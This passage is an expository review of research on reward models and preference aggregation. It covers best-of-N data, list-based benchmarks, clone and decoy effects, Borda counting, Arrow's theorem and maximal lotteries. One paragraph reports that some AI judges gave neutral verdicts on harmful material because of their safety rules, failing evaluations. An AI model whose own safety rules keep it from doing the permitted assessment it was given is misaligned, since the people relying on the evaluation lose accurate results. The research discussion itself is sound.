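| 8 | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.0015% |

When N is large, best-vs-random data compare the top response with responses of all qualities, but don't compare those other responses with each other. Best-vs-worst data compare the top response only with the worst one. Neither helps much in judging which of two middling responses is better.

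Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss by what they call connectivity, which compares how much two reward functions disagree about the reward gaps in the training pairs with how much they disagree about the gaps in the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first disagreement to the second, across any two functions that the training might produce. When it is low, two reward models can look alike on the training data and differ badly in use.

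Their accuracy guarantee contains an error term proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the connectivity. Raising N increases $N^2$ but tends to lower $\lambda$, so the best N depends on which effect is larger. With independent rejected answers, their measurements support the fall in connectivity better than their proof does. Their upper bound on $\lambda$ includes a term that doesn't shrink with N, as expected, because even in the limit the best answer is still compared with all the others.

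### How many answers to draw

The error term also shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise using a large N when preference labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, they advise using a small N and spending the saved computing time on more pairs.

The first test used artificial data with 16 items, each represented by 128 random numbers. A small neural network supplied the true scores, and a second network of the same design was trained on pairs with independent rejected answers. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger N, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

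The second test used real prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, stood in for the raters' true ranking. The new reward model was a frozen copy of Llama with a trainable scoring layer on top. Larger N again helped when pairs were few, and best-vs-worst pairs did better than best-vs-random ones. With more pairs, small N caught up but, unlike on the artificial data, never overtook large N. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs don't cover all answers evenly. Three other models showed the same broad pattern, though their results were noisier when pairs were few.

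In one comparison, training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Answers to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Two-way comparisons to find every winner | 30,720 | 8,192 |

The last row is a problem for the advice about scarce labels. A simple tournament finds the best of 16 answers in four rounds, but it needs 15 comparisons because every answer except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues give the number of comparisons as about log₂ N, which is actually the number of rounds. If raters can judge only two answers at a time, N = 2 requires less labelling and less generation. A large N saves labelling effort only when a rater can pick the best of many nearly as easily as the better of two. That may be true of 16 small images, the kind of case Pukdee and colleagues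 mention, but it seems unlikely for 16 long essays.

### Choosing what the model writes

A developer can also change the base distribution. The gap between two answers widens when more of the model's output ranks between them. Pukdee and colleagues call this share of the output "between mass". A larger N widens every gap, but changing the base distribution can widen the ones that matter most. For example, a safety team might want many mediocre answers in the data to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

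When the rejected answer is random, the share of output that lies between two answers is only a rough guide to the gap between them. In the earlier example, 40% of the output lies between quantiles 0.9 and 0.5, and another 40% between 0.5 and 0.1, but the gap for the lower pair is almost three times as wide.

In the experiments, Pukdee and colleagues kept N at 4 and used 512 best-vs-random pairs. They made answers from one band of the score range more or less common, with each band covering 30 percentage points of the distribution. They averaged the results over ten runs.

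The safety experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts and answers with harmlessness labels. As predicted, adding answers from around the 15th percentile improved accuracy most, and adding answers from around the 85th reduced it substantially. This suggests that a developer who keeps only good answers discards the comparisons that a safety reward model needs.

The results for GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, are harder to interpret. The advice for reasoning tasks was to keep many nearly correct answers, yet accuracy rose when the experimenters removed answers from the middle band. They attribute this to Llama already being good at these problems. Most of its answers scored around 25, the same as the correct test answers, while the wrong test answers averaged about 15. Removing some of the answers near 25 would leave a larger share between the two scores. That is plausible, but a developer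 could hardly have guessed from the advice alone which band to remove. The test was also easier than real use, because it included only pairs in which the correct answer already outscored the wrong one by at least two points.

On UltraFeedback, adding more answers of middling or high quality lowered accuracy, and removing some of them raised it. Its general requests need comparisons across a wide range of quality, so it seems better to choose answers that span that range.

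### Tests that ask for the best of several

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers, counting how often it scores the better one higher. A model can do well on this test and still fail at best-of-n selection. Suppose every test prompt has one good answer and five bad ones. One reward model always scores a single bad answer above the good one, so it gets 80% of the pairs right but never picks the good answer. Another ranks the good answer last on a fifth of the prompts and first on the rest. It also gets 80% of the pairs right, but it picks the good answer 80% of the time.

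Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *RMB*, a benchmark that includes both pairs and longer lists of answers. They collected 2,134 prompts that test helpfulness and 1,021 that test harmlessness, mostly from real conversations, and dropped those that a weak model handled well. Fourteen language models, from weak to strong, wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features of a good answer, then scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

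Each best-of-n list has one winner and two to five losers. A reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above all the losers, and the order of the losers doesn't matter. Any answer that scored higher than at least two others can be a winner, so a winner may be far from the best answer collected. For example, an answer that scored 3 can be the "best" in a list where the others scored 2 and 1.

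Zhou and colleagues tested 19 reward models and judges, which scored about 17.5 percentage points lower on lists than on pairs. Some drop is inevitable when a single error fails the whole list.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
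| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |

For helpfulness, the two tests rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be identical order). The lower correlation that Zhou and colleagues report for harmlessness, 0.65, looks more like the result of a printing error than a real difference, though they treat it as real. Their main table gives two models, both versions of Skywork-Critic, the same harmlessness score on pairs as on lists, 57.8% for one and 61.4% for the other. But the breakdown by type of harm has both models between 78% and 91% on pairs in every category, which is inconsistent with those overall scores. Without these two models, the correlation for the other 17 is about 0.91.

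Individual models can still change rank considerably. Among those 17, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth for harmlessness on pairs but tenth on lists. Judges of this kind dropped more on lists than models that output a single score. Zhou and colleagues note that these judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety rules, and one such verdict could be enough to fail a list.

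The labels limit what these figures can show. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78.0% of the harmlessness ones. GPT-4o came first overall, but it may have had an advantage because a closely related model chose the winners. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

### Does a good test score predict good selections?

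Zhou and colleagues also had reward models choose among five new answers to prompts from other benchmarks, and checked whether models that scored higher on the paper's tests made better choices. The correlations were positive, and generally higher for the tests that used lists than for those that used pairs. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark made up of pairs, predicted the results poorly. This part of the study covers only models that output a single score, and the main table has just eight of them, so adding a few more could easily change the exact correlations.

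In one version of the experiment, each of the five answers came from a different small model of similar ability. Zhou and colleagues didn't do the same with large models, because they had noticed that a reward model tended to favour one particular model's answers. A reward model that chooses well among one model's answers may therefore choose badly among answers from several models, so a score from either setting is weak evidence about performance in the other.

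*RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar link for code and maths. It used reward models to select among answers from Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and measured the gain over the single answer Tulu 2 gives when it always picks the most likely next word. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark produced larger gains.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also finds that accuracy on its tests is a strong signal for best-of-n performance but isn't sufficient for RLHF, where the result also depends on the training setup. It advises developers to apply the top reward model's recipe in their own setup rather than reuse the finished model. The log-ratio formula gives one reason accuracy isn't sufficient for RLHF, which is that reward models trained with N = 2 and N = 8 could rank every test pair identically, and so get the same score, yet steer RLHF towards different targets.

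## Duplicate answers and disagreement among raters

The analysis of best-of-N training data assumed that every rater ranks the answers in the same order. When raters disagree, the comparison set can determine which answer a reward model scores highest, even with unlimited data and careful labelling.

### How equivalent answers split the vote

Xu and colleagues illustrate a problem with IIA using a language model that has to guess a person's favourite pet, when half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices, so a logit model gives them equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it should have the same score. With all three options, the logit model then predicts a third of the choices for each. But a dog lover has no reason to switch to cats because "feline" was added, so "dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and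 "feline" should get a quarter each.

Because of IIA, the logit model predicts that the added answer will draw choices equally from "dog" and "cat", but a real duplicate draws them only from the answer it duplicates.

The same assumption can reverse a learned ranking. Suppose 60% of raters like two equivalent answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the other 40% like only $y_3$. Each rater sees all three and picks one. The majority divides evenly between its two answers, so the choices split 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model can reproduce these shares exactly, but only if

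$$s_3 - s_1 = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

The minority's answer therefore gets the highest reward. If raters see only $y_2$ and $y_3$, 60% choose $y_2$ and 40% choose $y_3$, so $s_3 - s_2$ is ln(2/3), or about −0.41. The majority's answer now has the higher reward, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Sets of more than two answers occur in practice. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer-service agent, whose choice then becomes training data. They work out when such data mislead a reward model that gives one score to each of two kinds of answer. Only the sets that contain both kinds matter. If the majority's preferred kind makes up a larger average share of the answers in those sets than the majority makes up of the raters, the model gives the minority's preferred kind the higher score.

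If the base model writes the majority's kind of answer with probability $q$, that average share is $(1+q)/3$ for sets of three. With $q = 0.9$ it is 63%, which exceeds 60%, so the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that most raters dislike. With $q = 0.5$ it is 50%, and the reward model scores the majority's kind of answer higher. A base model that writes mostly what the majority wants therefore produces more misleading data. Pairs don't have this problem, because a mixed pair always contains one answer of each kind.

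Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on real text, using a single prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to reply in a short sentence, while GPT-4 tended to add some detail. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether the set contained one such answer or three.

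The experimenters then trained reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. One was trained on 800 pairs, each with a GPT-3.5 answer and a GPT-4 answer, and the other on 800 sets of four, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. On new pairs, the model trained on pairs agreed with the raters about 70% of the time, which is roughly the most it could achieve by always preferring the same source. The model trained on sets of four agreed less than 50% of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. Under IIA, an answer that gets 30% of the choices against one rival should get only 12.5% against three rivals as good as that one. The GPT-3.5 answer still got about 30% in the sets of four, which a logit model can fit only by giving it a higher score than the GPT-4 answers.

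The models date from 2023, and Xu and colleagues set the three-to-one mixture themselves. They say other prompts gave similar results but report results only for this one. They also consider the flaw mild in the usual procedure, where raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a separate reward model.

A developer could convert each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, but only some conversions give the right order. If every training pair matches the chosen answer with one that the rater passed over, $y_3$ beats $y_1$ four times for every three times it loses, and the gap is still ln(4/3). The best-vs-random pairs described in the previous section have this form, so they can produce the same error when raters disagree. If raters rank all three answers instead, 60% of them put $y_1$ above $y_3$, and pairs taken from those rankings give the right order.

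Some training methods fail even when raters see only pairs. Inclusive learning has no separate reward model, and uses the language model's own probability of writing an answer as that answer's reward. It aims to reproduce the range of opinion, so if raters split 60 to 40 between two ideas, the model should express the first idea 60% of the time. But the method applies that ratio to individual wordings, making each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. If each idea has ten wordings, the model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the first has ten and the second has 100, the first idea's share drops to 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration, and expect both methods to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

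### Pairwise training counts total wins

Comparing answers in pairs prevents vote splitting, but a third answer can still reverse the order of two others. Suppose the possible answers to "What is your favourite colour?" are blue, red and green, and 55% of raters rank them in that order, while 45% rank them red, green, blue. If 100 raters compare every pair, the wins are as follows.

| Answer | Wins against blue | Wins against red | Wins against green | Total |
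|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Red | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| Green | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

If blue and red are the only answers, blue wins by 55 to 45. With green included, red has the most wins, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives red the highest score. The fitted scores imply that red beats blue about 63% of the time, although only 45% of raters prefer red to blue.

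The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training orders answers by their Borda counts, provided that every pair is equally common and the data are unlimited. The reason is visible in the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. Leaving aside any penalty on large scores, for every answer $a$,

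$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_b - s_a}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side is the number of rivals that $a$ is expected to beat under the model, and the right side is the number that $a$ beats in the data. A higher score means more expected wins, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score. The condition does not require the model to predict the winner of any particular pair correctly.

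In practice, pairs aren't equally common. If both answers in each pair are independent draws from the base distribution, each rival counts in proportion to how often the model writes it. The learned scores then order answers by their win rate against the base model. In the colour example, if the model writes blue and red equally often, red scores higher than blue once green makes up more than 10% of the output. The developer's choice of prompt or temperature could move green's share above or below 10%.

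In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use a version of this example with five raters and call red's victory counterintuitive, since most raters put blue first. Red's victory can be defended, though, because red is nobody's last choice, while 45% of raters rank blue last. Green's position may also carry information, because a rater who puts green between red and blue may dislike blue more than one who ranks red and blue next to each other. But this evidence depends on which other answers the model happens to write. If it never writes green, blue wins even though the raters and their feelings are the same.

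### What the reward model doesn't know about the raters

The disagreement in these examples comes from differences between raters that are a form of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is any information that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's identity is the obvious case. Hidden context also includes random errors of judgement and the instructions a rater followed, since some datasets mix comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness.

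In one example, a company's chatbot helps students apply to university. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. After training on customers' comparisons, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

Choosing the answer that most people prefer head to head would give the same result, because neither method accounts for how much each person gains or loses. If raters gave numerical ratings instead, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average rating for each answer, so a large loss to a few students could outweigh a small gain to many. This requires raters to use the numbers in comparable ways.

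No method of fitting comparisons can recover the average of raters' values. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct two populations that produce identical data about a pair of answers, $a$ and $b$. In the first, every rater values $b$ more than $a$ by 0.69 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and so chooses $a$ a third of the time. In the second, half the raters value $b$ more by a large amount, such as 4.6, and the other half value $a$ more by about 0.65. These raters also choose $a$ a third of the time on average, but their average gap in favor of $b$ is about 2 instead of 0.69. Raising 4.6 further, with a small adjustment to the other half's gap, can make the average gap arbitrarily large without changing the data.

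Borda counting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, the 55% who want blue could claim to prefer green to red. Red's total would fall from 145 to 90 and green's would rise to 100, so blue would win with 110. Each rater would only have to give false answers when comparing red with green.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method that estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests disagreement. They tested the method on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it identified answers on which the two aims conflicted. When they penalised answers with uncertain scores, the reward model preferred responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) much less often. The method detects disagreement, but a developer still has to decide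 whose preference should prevail, and penalising uncertainty is one way of deciding.

### Giving near-duplicates less weight

In voting theory, two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that a voting rule should be independent of clones. Removing one clone should neither help nor hurt a candidate outside the set of clones, and if a clone would have won, one of the remaining clones should still win. Red and green are clones because both groups of raters rank them next to each other. Adding green changes the winner from blue to red, so Borda counting is not independent of clones.

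Adding an exact copy of an answer can also change which answer wins, even if the copy does not win. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of raters. Raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ to $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ to $a$ 55% of the time. The table shows each answer's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

| Answer | With $a$, $b$ and $c$ | With a second copy of $c$ |
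|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 53% | 51% |
| $b$ | 50% | 54% |
| $c$ | 47% | 48% |

The second copy of $c$ moves $b$ into first place because $b$ usually beats $c$, while $a$ usually loses to it.

A developer can merge the data for exact copies, but a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, and rewordings are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones. Under this definition, adding an answer close enough to an existing one should change no learned reward by more than a small amount, and the two similar answers should get nearly the same reward. This is stricter than Tideman's condition, which concerns only the winner. The definition applies when the data match the raters' true preferences, because otherwise a new answer may bring useful extra comparisons.

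Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test, so the paper reweights the comparisons. Each answer becomes a point in a space of possible answers, usually through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have a third of the weight, adding a copy of $c$ splits $c$'s third evenly between $c$ and the copy, and the weights of $a$ and $b$ don't change. The weighted average win rates stay at 53%, 50% and 47%, and $a$ remains first.

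Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if raters value neighbouring answers almost equally. In one of their diagrams, three answers sit at the corners of a square, and a fourth is added a tenth of a side away from one of them. The combined weight at that corner rises from 37.5% to 42%. The change shrinks as the fourth answer gets closer to the corner, but it isn't zero.

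Their experiment used the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three kinds of raters with different interests. A second dataset included descriptions that focused on restaurants, which duplicated the food category. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Including the restaurant descriptions changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted method. The simulated raters had the same cyclic preferences as in the $a$, $b$, $c$ example, which is a favourable case for showing the problem. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often clones affect real training data.

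The repair depends on a measure of distance. "Boil it for six minutes" and "Boil it for sixteen minutes" may lie close together in an embedding space, so the method would treat them almost as one answer although they produce very different eggs. The developer also has to define the space of all possible answers. The main experiment used a high-dimensional cube, and others gave similar results, but much of such a space may not correspond to anything a model would write. An odd or garbled answer can get a large weight simply because no other answer is near it.

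The proof also assumes that every pair is compared many times, whereas a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. Grouping similar answers first would give each group more comparisons, but the result could depend on how the developer forms the groups.

The weighted method still counts wins, so it doesn't restore blue's victory. Even if red and green each have a quarter of the weight and blue has half, red's weighted win rate is 60% and blue's is 52.5%. The guarantee doesn't apply here because red and green, though clones in Tideman's sense, aren't nearly equal in value, since every rater prefers red to green.

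### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Comparing blue and red only with each other is one way to keep green from affecting the result. Under majority rule, one answer ranks above another if more raters prefer it. Blue beats red by 55 to 45, and beats green by the same margin. An answer that beats every other answer this way is called a Condorcet winner.

There may not be one. Suppose that Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so no answer is best by this rule. (A single judge can also produce a cycle, for different reasons.)

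The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other rule escapes the difficulty entirely. Take any rule that turns every possible collection of individual rankings, over three or more options, into one collective ranking without cycles. Arrow's theorem shows that it can't meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$.
- The collective order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each individual orders $x$ and $y$.
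- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The second condition is Arrow's version of IIA, which Borda counting violates. Suppose the 45% who put red first had ranked the answers red, blue, green. Blue would then have 155 wins and red 145. If these raters moved green between red and blue, red would come out ahead, although no rater had changed the order of red and blue.

Arrow's IIA differs from the IIA that Xu and colleagues criticise, which says that the ratio between two answers' shares of the choices stays constant whatever other answers are available. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace that version to the psychologist Duncan Luce. It is an assumption about how people choose, while Arrow's is a condition on how a rule combines their rankings. RLHF satisfies Luce's version because the reward model's formula builds it in, but violates Arrow's because training counts total wins.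 Xu and colleagues, who object that RLHF assumes IIA, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who object that it violates IIA, can therefore both be right.

Reward scores rank answers without cycles, so Arrow's theorem applies to any method that has to turn every possible collection of raters' rankings into reward scores. A developer who uses reward scores has to give up one of the theorem's conditions or assume that some patterns of disagreement won't occur.

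### Maximal lotteries

Instead of naming one winner, a rule can return a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the answers. To compare two lotteries, draw an answer from each and ask a randomly chosen rater which is better. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in this contest. If $M$ is a table in which each entry is the number of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's, minus the number who prefer the reverse, then a lottery $\pi$ is maximal when

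$$\pi^{\top} M \pi' \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Such a lottery always exists, even when majorities form a cycle, and linear programming can find it efficiently. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, so blue wins with or without green. For Ana, Bob and Carla, each colour gets a probability of one third.

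Maximal lotteries are also independent of clones. In the example where raters preferred $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are about 42.5%, 15% and 42.5%. A second copy of $c$ would share $c$'s 42.5% and leave the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ unchanged.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that the comparison behind maximal lotteries is the only one that treats all voters alike and meets Arrow's conditions, adapted to lotteries. Under the adapted independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the group's preference between two lotteries over any subset of the options depends only on how individuals rank lotteries over that subset. This condition doesn't require the probabilities in the winning lottery to stay the same when an option is added or removed.

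Their example has 100 delegates who must choose among four budget proposals.

| Delegates | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery gives A and B a sixth each, C two-thirds, and D zero. Brandl and Brandt treat these fractions as shares of a mixed budget, but the calculation is the same. Withdrawing D changes nothing, as their results guarantee for any option with zero probability. Withdrawing C instead leaves A ahead of both B and D, so A's probability rises from a sixth to 1 and B's falls from a sixth to zero, even though the group still prefers A to B by 70 to 30.

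Brandl and Brandt avoid Arrow's impossibility by allowing the collective preference to contain cycles. Arrow's theorem still rules out a collective ranking, so there is no list of scores that would show which answer is second best or how far it is behind the best. They also require each person to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better draw, regardless of how much better that draw is. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D must therefore be indifferent between getting C for certain and an even chance of A or D. This can be unreasonable for chatbot answers. If A is excellent, C is dull and D contains dangerous instructions, most people would choose C over an even chance of A or D.

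Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do well against the strongest opposing model, targets the maximal lottery. The proof assumes that indifferent raters choose at random. The researchers then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. Each experiment used 2,048 artificial comparisons to test ordinary RLHF against self-play preference optimisation (SPO), a method related to Nash learning.

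| Artificial raters | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two options: 60% prefer blue to red, 40% red to blue | Blue | Blue |
| Three options: 60% rank blue, red, green; 40% rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| Three options with a majority cycle | One colour, green in the run shown | Each about a third of the time |

SPO draws several answers from the current model, rewards each by the average share of raters who prefer it to the others drawn, and repeats this as the model changes. Each answer is therefore compared with the model's own recent output, which may explain why blue wins in the second experiment. Red does best while green is still common, but as the model stops writing green, red loses its easy wins against green and is compared more often with blue.

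These experiments confirm the theory in a case simple enough to calculate by hand. They don't show how well SPO approximates a maximal lottery over long answers, where the number of possible replies is enormous. The setup also made SPO's task somewhat easier. The program read the exact share of raters who preferred each colour from the dataset, and it made a tenth of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours. With real text, someone would first have to train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its errors would affect the result. SPO also trained for 30 epochs and RLHF for only four.

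Even an exact maximal lottery has drawbacks that users might not accept. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to every alternative, the lottery selects it with probability 1, however strongly the other 49% dislike it. If majorities form a cycle, two people who ask the same question may get different answers. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a defence of the method as perfectly fair, followed by the concession that the public would first have to be consulted about it, and perhaps educated.

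## Judges that see several answers at once

In the colour example, no rater changed their mind about blue and red. Green changed the result because training adds up many raters' choices. When one judge reads several answers together, a third answer can also change how that judge ranks the other two.

### Pointwise scores can't reverse an order

Li and colleagues write a pointwise score as $f(x, q, c)$, where $x$ is the situation, $q$ the question and $c$ the candidate. A setwise score, $g(x, q, c, C)$, can also depend on the comparison set $C$. Because $f$ doesn't depend on $C$, a deterministic pointwise scorer keeps two candidates in the same order when a third changes.

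Ties need a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. A scorer with random noise may change its ranking between runs, but the third candidate doesn't cause the change.

Many questions that sound comparative never require a judge to reverse its ranking of two answers when a third is added. For example, a pointwise scorer can find the shortest answer by counting words. Even if a new answer is the shortest, it doesn't change which of the other two is shorter.

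### When a reversal is correct

Finding the median does require a reversal, because the right choice depends on the whole set. So does picking a mid-priced restaurant from a list, or a suggestion that doesn't repeat the others. When software shows a customer-service agent three possible replies, a decent reply with a new idea may be more useful than a slightly better one that duplicates a reply already on the screen.

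Economists have often treated reversals as irrational. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition described in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, someone who chose $x$ when $y$ was available must not choose $y$ on another occasion when $x$ is available. The economist Amartya Sen made a counterexample famous. A guest who sees one apple left on the table may politely go without, but would take an apple if there were two. In another well-known case, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so they choose a small slice over a medium one, but take the medium one if there is also a large slice.

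One reply is that the options aren't the same in both situations. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so no preference has reversed once the descriptions include this difference. Similarly, a pointwise scorer can pick the median if the prompt states what the median is. But this reply needs a rule about which features of the set the descriptions may include, because without one, anyone could explain away every reversal, including foolish ones.

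Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone can't supply such a rule, because judging whether they are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For an AI judge, that outside reference is the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to find the right boiling time for an egg, adding an irrelevant answer shouldn't change the order of the others, but if it is to assemble three different suggestions, the order may have to change when an answer is added.

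A reversal can also correct a mistake. Suppose a judge prefers the shorter of two proofs until a third, badly written proof reveals an error in the shorter one. The judge should then prefer the longer proof, although a better judge would have ranked the two correctly from the start.

### Decoys

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one alternative (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). People often choose the target more when a decoy is present, which psychologists call the attraction effect. This shift is hard to justify because the decoy adds no information about the target or the competitor.

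*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for the effect. In one prompt, the model had to choose a nurse to hire, treating two kinds of experience as equally important.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
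| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy has less of both kinds of experience than the target, but more patient-care experience than the competitor. Across six occupations, adding the decoy made both models choose the target more often, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. The effect appeared in that case too when the experimenters gave the decoy the same degree as the target. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt didn't remove the bias. Decoys that were worse than both real candidates had little influence, so merely adding a weak candidate doesn't explain the effect.

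A decoy makes an existing candidate more likely to win, which is a stronger violation than a failure of IIA. The logit model rules this out because an extra candidate takes some of the choices from every existing one. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by sending in a second, weaker CV under another name. Best-of-n with a setwise judge might produce decoys without anyone planning it, since a model may express the same idea well in one answer and badly in several others.

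*Instructed to Bias*, an earlier study by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), found a less regular pattern. They asked models to choose between products that differed in price and quality, then added a decoy. When the decoy should have favoured the more expensive product, Flan-T5 chose that product 18 percentage points less often and Mistral-Instruct chose it 24 points more often. When the decoy should have favoured the cheaper product, Flan-T5 chose that product 20 points more often and Mistral-Instruct chose it 3 points less often. Both models responded to the decoy, but not consistently in the way people do.

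### Removing an answer or changing the order

In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to rank the four possible answers to 1,140 multiple-choice questions, then to rank them again with one answer removed. They measured how similar the new order was to the original order of the same three answers, with 100% meaning no change. Similarity was between 65% and 81% when they removed a wrong answer, but only between 50% and 66% when they removed the correct one.

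The larger change is less worrying than it looks, because the three answers left after removing the correct one are all wrong, and there may be no good reason to rank them in any particular order. The changes after removing a wrong answer are harder to justify, but the missing option may not have caused all of them. Removing an option also moves the later ones up the list, and the same models were sensitive to position. When the experimenters swapped two options, GPT-4o kept its preference for only 67% of pairs.

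Valkanova and Yordanov controlled for position by presenting the candidates in every possible order and averaging the results. Without such a control, an experimenter can mistake a position effect for a decoy effect.

These studies used models from 2022 to 2024, so they are mainly of historical interest. More recent evidence is available on the related question of whether a judge chooses differently when it sees all the answers at once. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the best of four answers to each of 240 questions about images. The judges either compared the answers in all six possible pairs, with the answer that won most often ranked first, or saw all four together. The table shows how often they agreed with human annotators about the best answer.

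| Judge | Six pairwise comparisons | All four at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% |

With 240 questions, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but the drops for InternVL3-78B and R1-Reward are too large for that. R1-Reward is a reward model designed to compare two answers, which may explain its difficulty with four. The two proprietary models did about equally well either way, but each may still have made different choices in the two formats, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

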